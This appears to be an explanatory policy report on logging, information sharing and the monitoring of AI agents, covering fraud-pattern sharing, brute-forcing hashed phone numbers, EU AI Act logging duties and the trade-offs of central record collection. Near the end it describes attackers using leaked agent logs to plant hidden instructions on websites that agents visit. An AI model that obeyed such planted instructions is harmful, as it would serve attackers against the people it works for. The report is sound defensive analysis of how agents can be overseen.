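Companies can share what they have learned about an attack without sharing all their records. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Companies also share information case by case. Anthropic passed on technical signals about the accounts copying Claude, and OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials to confirm that they were investigating the same attack. The comparison helped explain the break-in but came too late to stop it, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

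In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the international payments network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Reid and colleagues present the trial as a model for agents that look for fraud across several institutions. Sharing patterns works best when criminals reuse their methods, and a new scheme may pass through several banks before any of them has a pattern to share.

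Companies sometimes share scrambled identifiers so that they can find matches without revealing names, but someone may be able to recover the identifiers by trying every possibility. There are only 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, for example, so a machine that can scramble a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds and match the results to the shared list. Companies need a secret key or a more elaborate cryptographic method to prevent this.

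### Logging duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The system's provider and the business that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. People must also be able to oversee the system effectively. The Act classes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. It could therefore require logging for the bank's credit agent but not for its fraud checks.

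These duties were to begin in August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

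In the bank example, six months of full text without the repeats would take about 0.3 terabytes, so the minimum isn't a heavy burden. But the minimum applies to the logs each company controls and doesn't require the companies to use a common trace identifier. A bank that wants to reconstruct a decision across its suppliers will have to require one in its contracts.

### One collection or many

The strongest reason to collect records centrally is that some harm shows only in the combined data. If a fraud ring sends one application to each of 20 banks, each bank sees an ordinary customer, but a central monitor could see that all 20 applications have the same passport photo. Chan and colleagues note a similar practice in finance, where the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifiable data on large traders to add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

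Such a collection would also be a powerful surveillance tool. As people hand more of their work and private affairs to agents, the agents' records show more of what those people do. A few cloud companies run much of the world's computing, so requiring them to monitor agents would let them, or a government that could compel them, observe a large part of society. Even people with nothing illegal to hide might avoid using an agent to contact a journalist or ask about an illness.

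A central store would also be worth more to thieves. After five years, the bank in the example would have passport scans and credit histories for about nine million applicants in one place. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could also use leaked logs tied to agents' identifiers to learn which agents are worth targeting and which websites those agents visit, and then plant hidden instructions on those sites.

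For most work, it is probably better for companies to keep their own records, agree on a trace identifier and a minimum retention period, and join the records only for a specific investigation. A thief would then have to break into several companies to get the same information. But because nobody joins the records until somebody suspects a problem, this arrangement would do little to find the fraud ring in the first place. Companies could make such problems easier to detect by regularly sharing a few narrow signals, such as reused passport photos or stolen access keys. Full central collection is easier to justify where there are few users and a missed case could do great harm, as with agents that make very large trades or order dangerous pathogens.
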